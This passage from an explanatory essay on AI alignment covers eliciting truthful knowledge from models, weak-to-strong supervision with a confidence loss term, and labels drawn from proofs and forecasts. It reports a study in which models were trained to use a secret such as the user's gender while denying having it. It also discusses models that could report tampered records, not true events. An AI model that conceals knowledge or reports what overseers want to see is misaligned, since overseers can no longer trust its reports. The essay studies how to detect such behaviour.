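These results show that training can favour truth over a rival that fits the labels equally well. However, the wrong answers came from models that were already competent in the subjects and had been lightly fine-tuned on simple rules. The experiment did not test a rival that tracks human belief, because people knew the answers to all the questions. Results also depend on the data. Canavan and colleagues found that probes trained on easy labelled comparisons became unreliable when another feature was more prominent than truth.

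Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) later trained models to use a piece of information, such as the user's gender, but to deny having it. In their paper, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, the most effective ways of extracting the secret made the model continue from an opening that the researchers had written. Here too, they could measure success only because they had chosen the secret themselves.

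### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Burns and other researchers at OpenAI studied mistaken labels in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They fine-tuned a strong language model on labels from a weaker one, which stood in for people supervising a model more capable than they are. The strong model could learn to reproduce the weaker model's mistakes.

They added a confidence term that trains the strong model partly on its own answers. Let p be its credence in a statement, y the weak label, and s the model's own answer, which is 1 if p is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The loss is

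(1 − α) × CE(p, y) + α × CE(p, s),

where CE is the logarithmic penalty for giving credence p when the label is y or s, and α is the weight on the model's own answer.

The effect is easiest to see for a single credence, with the threshold at 1/2. Suppose the weak label is "false". If p starts below 1/2, both terms push it toward 0. If p starts above 1/2, the loss is

−(1 − α) log(1 − p) − α log p,

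which has its minimum above the threshold at p = α if α is greater than 1/2. With α at 0.75, a credence of 0.6 rises to 0.75 despite the contrary label, while a credence of 0.4 falls to 0. The term therefore lets the strong model keep a disagreement that it already has, but it cannot tell whether the strong model or the label is right. As with other forms of sharpening, the result depends on the starting credences.

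When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about 25% of the performance gap without the confidence term and nearly 80% with it. The gap is the difference between the weak supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy of the strong model trained on correct labels. Results were less consistent on other tasks, and a large gap remained when models were trained to predict which chatbot responses people prefer.

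These gains do not conflict with Friedl and colleagues' result about learnable mistakes, which assumes that the evaluator's feedback is the whole training objective, because the confidence term changes that objective. But the experiments may understate the danger, as Burns and colleagues acknowledged, because human mistakes may be easier for a future model trained on a great deal of human writing to imitate than a small model's mistakes were for GPT-4.

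### Labels from proofs and events

A label can come from observation instead of human judgement. Friedl and colleagues mention the discovery of Neptune, whose position astronomers had calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846, Johann Galle found the planet through a telescope, about one degree from the calculated position. This settled whether the planet was there, which no astronomer could previously have determined by looking.

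A computer program can check every step of a formal mathematical proof, so it can label a theorem correctly even if no person understands the proof or most mathematicians expected the theorem to be false. These labels can therefore expose a candidate that tracks expert opinion instead of truth. If experts were wrong about 5% of the statements that proofs later settled, 60 random labels from that set would have a 95% chance of including at least one statement the experts got wrong.

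Proofs can label only the statements that people or programs manage to prove or refute. Someone must also check that the formal statement means what it was intended to mean, which brings back some human judgement. And a theorem about prime numbers does not logically constrain a claim about medicine, so using mathematical anchors to choose a truth direction for medicine requires assuming that the model represents truth in the same way in both subjects.

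A model might also learn to report whether a statement has a short proof instead of whether it is true. Every labeled statement has a short proof or refutation, so the labels would not distinguish the two. A consistency check could, because the model would call both a statement and its negation false if neither had a short proof. Using labels and consistency checks together can rule out more than using either alone.

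Forecasts provide labels for other subjects. Once an election or a drug trial is over, the outcome can show that a confident expert was wrong. But a single outcome is weak evidence about a probability. Suppose one forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of a series of independent events, another gives 60%, and the events happen 70% of the time. On average, it takes about 140 events before the results favour the better forecaster by 20 to 1. Related events, such as the results of one election in many districts, provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. The outcomes must also be absent from the model's training data.

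Some questions never resolve, such as what a jailed suspect would have done if released. When a forecast does resolve, the label comes from a record of the event. In the vault example, "the camera will show a diamond tomorrow" can resolve as true after a thief has tampered with the camera. A model that predicts records and one that predicts events would give the same answer to every question whose label comes from the camera.

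The owners could distinguish these models by opening the vault and testing the diamond on randomly chosen nights. If the two models disagreed on 1% of nights, 300 inspections would give a 95% chance of finding a disagreement, provided the thief had not also found a way to fool the test.
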